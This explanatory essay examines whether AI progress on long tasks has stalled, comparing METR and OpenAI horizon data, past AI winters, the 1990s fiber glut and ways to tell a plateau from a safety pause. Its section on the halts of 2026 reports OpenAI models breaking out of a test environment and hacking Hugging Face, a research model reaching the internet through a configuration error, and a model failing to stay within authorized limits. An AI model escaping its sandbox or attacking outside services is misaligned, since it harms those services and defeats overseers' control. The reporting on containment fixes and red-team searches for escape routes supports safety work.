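Ramez Naam argued in September that these figures showed a stall. By his reading, the 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. In November OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method, and Naam put the horizon at about 16 minutes, after adjusting it upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools. Google's data gave about 9 minutes.

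Naam finds that METR's trend implies horizons for current models 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap comes from differences in how human time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, and a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about threefold for OpenAI. The implied horizons are also extrapolated from scores on the capabilities index. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but this comparison understates the gap because OpenAI was using newer models by October.

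The same November data show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both readings can be right. The table below is based on METR's curve, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month. It treats the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two groups.

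| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, doubling about every five months, slightly slower than the trend on METR's tasks. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed. The calculation is rough, since it uses two data points for each month and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, but the October value is close to Naam's.

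Success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. One explanation is that some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. An agent that follows Ord's rule with a half-life of three hours has an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. If 15% of requests are impossible for anyone, that horizon drops to 16 minutes, even though the agent is just as capable. If 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it depends on how many such requests there are.

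The other explanation is that agents still make careless mistakes on easy work. Some of OpenAI's evidence supports this. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must correct. Such mistakes limit reliability, and clearer instructions would not remove them.

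Success rates also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models for users. The average can therefore change just because researchers give agents a different mix of tasks. If researchers give agents harder tasks as they improve, the published success rates will understate the improvement.

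The figures also come from OpenAI, which has an interest in impressive results and estimates how long its own tasks would take. That is a reason to be more careful about the rise in success on longer tasks, but it doesn't undermine Naam's case, since the numbers he relies on are unflattering.

### What would show a stall

To show that language models had stalled on long tasks, researchers would have to test a series of new models on the same tasks and find little improvement, even though companies were still increasing the computing power used to train the models. The tasks would need to be hard enough that the best model failed many of them. Otherwise, scores would level off even if later models were more capable.

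The series would also have to be long to show a stall. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year but only 1.7-fold in three months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to about 15 months of growth at that rate. Three months without growth near the top of METR's scale would therefore be very weak evidence of a stall, but a flat year on tasks well within the scale would be hard to dismiss.

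Publishing results at several success rates would help show what kind of stall had occurred. If the 50% and 80% horizons both stopped growing, models would have stopped learning to do longer work. If only the 80% horizon stopped growing, researchers would have to examine the failures on short tasks. They could ask skilled people to try the same requests with the same tools, and leave out any request that people also failed, because the fault would lie with the request. The remaining failures would be evidence that reliability had stalled.

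Judgment needs to be measured separately over time, because models could keep improving at work that a program can check while making no progress on work that it can't. METR could repeat its November exercise with each new generation of models. If its researchers still found no useful designs after a year or two, Marcus and Naam would have a much stronger case.

The implied 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks is the closest thing to a stall in the current data. It grew about 1.3-fold from March to October, whereas doubling every four months would have meant 3.4-fold growth. Google has published such figures for only one period, so they can't yet show whether growth has slowed there too.

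## How a slowdown now would differ from earlier winters

Suppose the flat 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks is the start of a real stall, and by the end of 2027 nobody disputes that models are still good at short jobs but have stopped improving on long ones. AI would then have far more paying customers and far more debt than in any earlier slump.

The table compares this stall with the slumps of 1966, 1973 and 1987. The last column is a forecast.

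| | 1966: machine translation | 1973: Britain and the US | 1987: expert systems | A stall now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | A few US agencies | Britain's research council and ARPA | Companies, investors and governments | Hyperscalers, shareholders and lenders |
| What had been promised | Automatic translation in three to five years | Speech understanding and, from some scientists, human-level machines in the 1980s | Programs as good as specialists, and self-driving vehicles | Machines that can do most office work |
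| What already earned its keep | Almost nothing | Very little, though DENDRAL helped chemists | XCON and some other rule-based systems | Chatbots and coding tools, at least in sales |
| What stopped | Most US research on translation | Major British projects, and US robotics and speech programs | The Lisp machine market and, later, some research budgets | Probably the largest training runs and many debt-funded data centers |
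| What survived | The rest of AI, and SYSTRAN | The main US laboratories | Rules inside ordinary software, and statistical methods | Probably today's models, the buildings and their power connections |

### What the comparison suggests

In 1966 and 1973, one unfavorable review could influence nearly everyone who paid for the research, but no committee has that power now. Milmo (2026), in *‘We could hit a wall’*, reports Morgan Stanley's forecast that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centers by 2028. The large cloud companies' own cash would cover half, and the rest would have to come from sources such as private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

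These investors could still all pull back at the same time. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) describes the boom as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each large company overinvests because wasting money is less dangerous than falling behind. An obvious stall in progress would weaken this reasoning, because if bigger models are no longer clearly better, a company that cuts its budget has less to fear from a rival that doesn't.

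Investors and analysts disagree about how much AI must achieve to justify the spending on it. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia argues that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could justify the spending proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that changing search, advertising and software would be a huge opportunity even without AGI. He also noted that oil and gas companies spend $600 billion a year on extraction. The four largest hyperscalers now expect to spend more than that in 2026, so his comparison is less reassuring than it was in January. But much of the work Evans describes consists of short tasks, so a stall in AI's progress on long tasks would weaken Cahn's case for investing more than Evans's.

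AI products also bring in far more money than those of the 1980s. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 150 times what Symbolics earned in its best year, ignoring inflation. It is less clear whether the products pay for themselves. Microsoft and Amazon together earn $60–70 billion a year from AI and are investing roughly $400 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*.

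That comparison exaggerates the present gap, because the equipment will last for several years. If it lasts five years, the cost of this year's purchases works out to about $80 billion a year. But if the two companies buy the same amount every year, by the fifth year they will be writing off $400 billion annually. Their AI revenue would have to grow about sixfold to cover the equipment alone, before electricity and staff.

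Whether an AI system survives a slump depends partly on how much upkeep it needs. An expert system like XCON soon began making mistakes unless staff kept changing its rules. A trained language model is a file of weights that anyone with a copy can run, even if the company that made it goes bankrupt. Its knowledge of events goes out of date, but it can still do tasks such as summarizing a contract.

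### The likely order of events

In the late 1980s, the firms that sold Lisp machines failed because customers stopped buying. In a slowdown now, investors would probably leave before customers did. One sign of this is that the selloff since October began while sales were still growing.

Companies that borrowed to build data centers would be in trouble first. A company might expect to earn $4 billion a year in rent from a data center and owe its lenders $3 billion a year. If rents came in 40% below plan, it would earn only $2.4 billion and couldn't make its payments, even if every chip worked and most customers stayed. A company that had built with its own cash would have made a poor investment but could keep operating.

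If progress stalled, model developers would have less reason to pay for ever larger training runs. They could use the chips to serve customers instead, while rivals caught up with the leader and competed on price. The price of a fixed level of ability can already fall quickly, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Chip rents have been rising this year, so better methods must account for at least some of the savings. With fewer chips needed for training, rents would probably fall too.

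Falling prices help customers but make it harder for sellers to meet fixed commitments. If the price of a task halves every year, a company has to double the number of tasks it sells each year to keep its revenue steady.

There is room for that kind of growth, because most firms have adopted little AI so far. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using it in July 2026. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect on earnings from AI, the same share as a year earlier. Individuals have adopted AI faster. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023.

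Many large businesses still need to organize their old data and restructure their work before they can use AI throughout an operation, and they worry about errors and data security, according to *A cold shower for the AI mania*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money. None of this work requires a better model. A stall might even encourage some firms to start, since a manager who expects a much better model in six months has a reason to wait. But it would also limit what firms could do with AI. They could automate replies to customers, for example, but couldn't hand over a month-long project.

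### What happened to the fiber networks of the 1990s

The American telecom industry, which laid far too much optical fiber in the late 1990s, is the best-documented case of a useful technology whose builders went bankrupt. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a Wall Street Journal report from the bust, Dreazen traces the mistake to a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but growth then slowed to roughly a doubling every year. The claim came from a subsidiary of WorldCom, which reportedly counted the capacity of its cables as traffic.

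In *What caused the telecom crash*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko measures the glut in fiber-optic capacity from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The length of fiber in the ground grew fivefold, and engineers learned to send many more colors of light down each fiber, which multiplied its capacity by 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

If capacity matched demand in 1997, it was 125 times demand four years later. Demand would have taken seven years to catch up if it had doubled every year, and 14 years if it had grown 40% a year, the rate an executive at WorldCom thought possible for 2003.

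Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the fiber was in use and that the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, or 88% in total. Most long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy, but their cables remained. Dreazen warned that the carriers could come out of bankruptcy without debts and undercut the survivors.

Network equipment suppliers suffered as well. Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their stock market value, according to *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* (Onwurah, 2026). Chi Onwurah, now a British member of parliament, was an engineer at a telecom equipment company that also went under. She cites that company as an example of vendor financing, the telecom industry's version of today's circular deals.

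Customers hardly noticed the telecom crash. Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecom services was still rising at the time. This is the most encouraging part of the parallel for people who use AI.

In a 2023 message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko explains that Global Crossing planned its transatlantic cable for demand that doubled every year, which was about right. The company still failed, largely because competitors who believed inflated forecasts built cables too. An AI company that predicts its own demand correctly could be ruined in the same way if others build enough to drive down its prices.

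The telecom industry took between three and ten years to recover, depending on the measure. Noam (2006) writes that network companies halved their capital spending and telecom research "withered", and that the industry stabilized in 2004. Companies laid relatively little new fiber for most of the decade. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles of fiber in the United States, the most since 2000, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*.

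The loss of research matters most for AI. If a stall caused a crash, researchers could lose the money they needed to get past the stall.

### Why chips are a worse thing to be left with

Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fiber never carried traffic because better fiber came along, although people often say, as The Business Times does, that it filled up in the end. The empty pipes proved more useful. Builders had often laid four pipes and filled only one, and carriers later pulled the new fiber through some of the others. He stresses that he would like real data on both points.

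In a data center, the chips are like the old fiber, and the building and its power connection are like the pipes. Most of the money goes into the chips. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recently put the cost of capacity at about $15 billion a gigawatt. Jensen Huang's estimate was $80–100 billion. Zuckerberg's figure probably leaves out most of the chips, and if so, the long-lived part is only 15% to 19% of the total. Microsoft spent a roughly similar share, about 25% of its capital spending, on long-lived assets last quarter.

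Microsoft now expects its buildings and data centers to last 25 years instead of 15. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* calls the change convenient for accounting because it spreads the cost over more years. The article also cites a study that found an average life of 11.3 years.

Investors argue much more about the chips. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its owner assumes it will last four years, but $5,000 a year if the owner assumes eight. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the biggest technology companies will understate these expenses by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

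This year's prices contradict the idea that chips quickly become worthless. Zuckerberg said Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, is worth more than it was a year ago. The H100's rental price has risen 35% since January, and even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

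But those rents reflect a shortage, which a stall might end. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, so with plenty of new chips for sale, a six-year-old chip should be worth about an eighth of its original price. New equipment at the two ends of a fiber cable made cable already in the ground more useful, but nobody can upgrade an old chip that way. If a glut took seven years to clear, most of today's chips would be obsolete by then.

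An AI glut would probably be much smaller, though. If half of all AI chips were used for training and all training stopped, customers' use would only have to double to fill the idle half. Chips already on order would add to the surplus, but it seems unlikely to approach the 125-fold excess of 2001. The hyperscalers also earn far more cash than the fiber builders did, as IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* points out, so they could afford to wait for demand to catch up.

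### How bad the aftermath would be

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would see slow progress after a stall as ordinary. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" technologies. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On this view, how fast organizations can change limits how fast those effects arrive, so a few years without better models would do the economy little harm.

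Critics reply that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Most software developers started using coding assistants within one to four years of their release, and the Anthropic report says AI reached a level of use in two years that took the internet about five. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also sets out the argument that advanced systems could speed their own adoption by adapting to each workplace, learning on the job and solving problems that arise when they are introduced. Those are long tasks, which models can't do in the scenario here, so a stall would make Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable more likely, even if that timetable is too slow for AI in general.

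Decades are normal for a technology but far too long for a lender who expects to be repaid in five years. The view that decades are normal is therefore compatible with Yoshua Bengio's warning that AI progress could stall. He thinks a stall is unlikely, but he told Milmo it could cause a real financial crash because many investors expect advances to continue at about the current pace.

Such a crash could hit several debt markets at once, according to David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, because AI companies borrow through ordinary corporate bonds, junk bonds, private credit and securities backed by data-center rents. In January, AI-related companies accounted for about 15% of America's investment-grade corporate debt. Losses would also reach ordinary savers, since seven technology companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500 share index. *When it all comes crashing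 down* (2025), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the same point about Americans who own shares.

A crash can happen even if technical progress doesn't stall. *Toward a new AI winter?*, a 2026 paper, models how the spread of an innovation through a network can by itself produce booms and busts.

Others expect a crash followed by a recovery. Fortune (2025) reports that John Thornhill of the Financial Times advises readers to prepare for both a crash and a later "golden age". The Takshashila Institution calls the boom a "productive bubble" and thinks the infrastructure will very likely outlast the companies that paid for it. Their argument relies on the examples of railways and fiber, which last a long time, so it is stronger for the buildings than for the chips.

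How soon technical progress resumed would depend on whether researchers had a new method ready, which can't be judged from these precedents. Reasoning models appeared two months before the press reports that pre-training was slowing. After 1969, by contrast, researchers took 17 years to adopt backpropagation for neural networks. A recovery in share prices wouldn't shorten a delay like that, although cheap idle chips might help people test more ideas.

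### What it would mean for regulation

Policymakers would have to distinguish what models can do from how widely people use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that rules written for rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may not manage the risks. A stall would give regulators time to understand a fixed set of abilities. But more people and companies would keep starting to use those abilities, and the harm from mistakes and misuse could grow too.

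Narayanan recommends policies that make society more resilient and help AI spread. That advice would still apply if progress stalled, since neither aim depends on better models. Onwurah is more concerned with the financial risk, and wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to plan for a crash.

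## How to tell a plateau from a pause

If AI progress stopped, lenders and regulators would need to know whether companies were holding back models for safety or researchers had run out of ways to improve them. In the first case better models would probably arrive later, while in the second many half-built data centers would lose their purpose. From outside, both would look like months in which no model beats the record.

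### Five causes of a quiet stretch

A quiet stretch can have at least five causes:

- a technical plateau, despite enough money and chips
- a cut in money, so that developers can't pay for larger training runs
- a shortage of chips or power, so that developers can pay but suppliers can't deliver
- a deliberate halt to training, or to the release of finished models
- tests with too few hard problems left, so that better models can't get better scores

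The table lists what each cause should lead to. These predictions come from reasoning about how each constraint works, because nobody has five clean cases to compare.

| Cause | New records across rival developers | Results at equal compute | Gap between internal and released models | Prices | Once the constraint lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Rare everywhere, even on new and harder tests | Flat | Small | A given ability gets cheaper as rivals catch up, and chip rents eventually fall | More money changes little until someone finds a new method |
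| Cut in money | Rarer, first at companies that depend on borrowing | Still improving, perhaps more slowly | Small, because companies need to sell what they have | Borrowing costs rise and chip rents fall | Gradual recovery, over a year or more |
| Shortage of chips or power | Rarer, except at companies with their own supply | Still improving | Possibly wide, because the best model may need too many chips to offer to everyone | Chip rents and usage charges rise | Recovery as new data centers open |
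| Deliberate halt | None from the companies that stopped, but others continue | Still improving in small experiments | Widens if companies hold back releases, but not if they hold back training | Little change | Recovery within weeks or months, perhaps with a jump |
| Exhausted tests | Scores bunch near the maximum | Flat on old tests, improving on harder ones | Invisible on old tests | Customers still pay extra for the newest models | Differences reappear as soon as someone introduces a harder test |

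Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute shows whether gains come from better methods or bigger budgets. Suppose a developer trains a model in January that scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and another in December, with the same compute, that scores 136. Its methods have improved, so if the highest public score stayed flat that year, the reason must be something else, such as a freeze on larger runs. If the December model also scored 130, and ten times the compute raised that only to 131, the developer would have good evidence of a plateau. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for the leading models because companies seldom publish how much compute they used.

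### The halts of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covers OpenAI's August 18 announcement that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

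Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks that a model practices on during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it also halted internal use of its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian news article *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

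OpenAI had teams of agents search for ways out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says the September pause lasted 11 days.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Customers got a later version instead. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) lists version 6.2 among the models that OpenAI agreed on December 2 to supply to a coding tool.

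The latest halt is still in progress. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better, but smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

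### Why outsiders could mistake a halt for a plateau

Epoch AI's index went almost three months without a new record in the summer of 2026, but models inside Anthropic were improving quickly. The company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any model the public had seen. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed.

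According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the pace of progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. But even at 1.1, progress would have been slightly faster than before. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so Anthropic was probably getting more from each unit of compute, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

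A company's public statements may not reveal the gap either. METR reviewed the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

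News of a pause can also arrive late. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, but the public learned of it on September 25 and of its end on October 23, so anyone relying on announcements would have thought it lasted four weeks.

The effects of a pause take even longer to appear. Anthropic released new models on November 9, during the period when it would otherwise have begun pre-training its next model, and those releases hid the delay. If the delay causes a gap in Anthropic's releases, it will come well into 2027, when people may have forgotten the reason and blame the technology.

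A company whose next model had disappointed might delay it and call the delay a safety measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when training starts. But it also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure makes it likely that the company moved the date, but doesn't establish why. Outside evaluators could help establish the reason by testing a held-back model and publishing the scores, since a disappointing model would probably score poorly.

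### How to recognize the halts of 2026

OpenAI's repairs are one clue that its halt in training was a pause rather than a plateau. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring. None of this would help a model learn, so if learning had been the problem, it would have recurred in October.

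OpenAI's return to work also fits a halt, but its new releases are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI had largely built GPT-6 Astra before the August announcement, so the September record can't show that training recovered. GPT-6.2 Astra came after both pauses, but much of the work on it may have been done earlier.

When a halt lasts longer, rivals' progress is a stronger test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a halt at one American company can't keep the overall record flat for more than a few months, because a rival will overtake it. Even if every American company stopped, Chinese developers should set a new record within about a year. A longer period without a new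 record would need another explanation, which might be the shortage of advanced chips in China.

The six-week delay is too small to see on a chart. At its recent rate of 14 points a year, the index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, less than the 2.5 points that separated GPT-5 from the best model before it. Holding back a finished model can have a larger effect. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei has said Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and at the same rate the index rises nearly 5 points in four months.

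Prices are mixed evidence. Chip rents have risen this year, as they would in a shortage, whereas a long plateau would lower them. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't see it as a sign of technical trouble. The size of the gain means little, though, because the stock was joining an index that day and index funds had to buy it.

The next quiet period will be harder to classify as a plateau or a pause because several constraints now overlap. Lenders have become more cautious, power and memory chips are scarce, and one of the leading companies is deliberately waiting.

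### How long without a record is suspicious

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of when to start worrying. The lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times in the 28 months from February 2024 to June 2026, or about 0.6 times a month. If records arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none for a given number of months is:

chance = e^(−rate × months)

| Months without a record | Chance at 0.6 a month |
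|---|---|
| 3 | 16% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 12 | 0.07% |

By this test, the lull in the summer of 2026 was unremarkable, but six months without a record would be reason to suspect a plateau. OpenAI's two training pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, were too short to explain a gap that long. Even if every developer had stopped for those 25 days, the chance of a six-month gap would rise only from 3% to about 4%.

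But GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. At the later rate, the chance of that was about one in 1,500, so the test would have indicated a plateau with great confidence, when in fact progress sped up.

The 3% also depends on when the count begins. It starts in February 2024, near the end of GPT-4's long lead, so it leaves out the quiet period that came before the busy one. Starting in March 2023 gives 17 changes in 39 months and raises the chance of a six-month gap to 7%.

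The figure applies to a single six-month period chosen in advance, but people who follow AI watch continuously and notice any gap. If records arrive at a constant rate, the chance of at least one six-month gap in 28 months is about 30%. Companies also tend to respond to each other's launches with their own, so records come in clusters, with longer lulls between them than the formula assumes.

Counting records also treats a gain of a tenth of a point the same as a gain of five points. Six months without a record is therefore not enough to announce a plateau, though it is a good reason to look at the other evidence. Measuring the points gained over a year would be slower but more reliable.

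### Whether these signals would have worked in 1973 and 1987

Much of this evidence didn't exist in 1973. Laboratories sold almost nothing and had few shared tests, so there were no useful prices and few records. They also had no stock of secret models, because researchers made their names by publishing what they built.

An observer who compared countries could have concluded that Britain's trouble was largely local, because confidence in AI collapsed there while the main American laboratories kept most of their money and went on producing new programs. Comparing methods would have been less encouraging, because general-purpose problem solvers disappointed people in both countries. Lighthill was close to right about a plateau in that kind of program, but it didn't extend to programs with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, such as DENDRAL.

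Almost anyone would have mistaken the pause in speech recognition for a plateau. The Bakers' statistical program at IBM used the approach that eventually worked, but it was slow, and nobody would have counted it as a record.

The signals would have worked better in 1987. An observer who compared prices would have seen that cheaper workstations were displacing Lisp machines. This hurt Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, but it didn't show that AI programs had stopped improving. Within four years, other groups had trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, used a computer to drive a vehicle at 100 km/h in Munich, and begun using statistics to translate text. Results like these rule out a plateau across the whole field.

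An observer would have had to look beyond work labeled AI, though, since IBM's statistical researchers didn't use that term for theirs. Someone who watched only expert systems would have seen a technical plateau, and would have been right about those programs.

When large-scale funding returned to AI, it went to neural networks, and expert systems never regained their separate market. This is the clearest evidence that expert systems had reached their limits while the field as a whole had not, but it took more than 20 years to emerge.

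### What forecasters are watching

Forecasters have mostly described what faster progress would look like, so slower progress would show up as a failure to meet their markers.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, tracks the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Todd considers the crucial question to be whether Anthropic can keep growing almost as fast once it earns most of the revenue.

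Anthropic's revenue may already be growing more slowly than Todd describes. Its run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October. Twelve months of growth at that pace would multiply it nearly fivefold, about half the growth Todd describes. One month is too little to establish a trend, and revenue is a poor guide to the cause of a slowdown. Revenue could fall short because models had stopped improving, or because Anthropic lacked chips, cut prices or held back its best models.

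METR's estimate of the speed of progress at Anthropic is a more direct marker. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, but the low end of its range is not. If METR repeats the estimate in 2027 and gets a figure close to 1, the acceleration will have been temporary, perhaps because one unusually large model produced a jump that later models didn't sustain.

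Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the old pace returned by late 2027, either METR would have missed something or companies would have chosen to slow down.

Anthropic's own marker is two years of progress in one year. It said in August that its models hadn't reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. If those dates pass without such systems, progress will have been slower than forecast, but not necessarily slower than before.

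New rules could make all these markers harder to interpret. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, so a 90-day wait could last longer than the time between one model and the next. If the law applied to every American company, it would slow them all at once, and observers could no longer tell a halt from a plateau by comparing them. They would have to rely on the progress of Chinese developers, small experiments at equal compute, and what happened when the waiting period ended.
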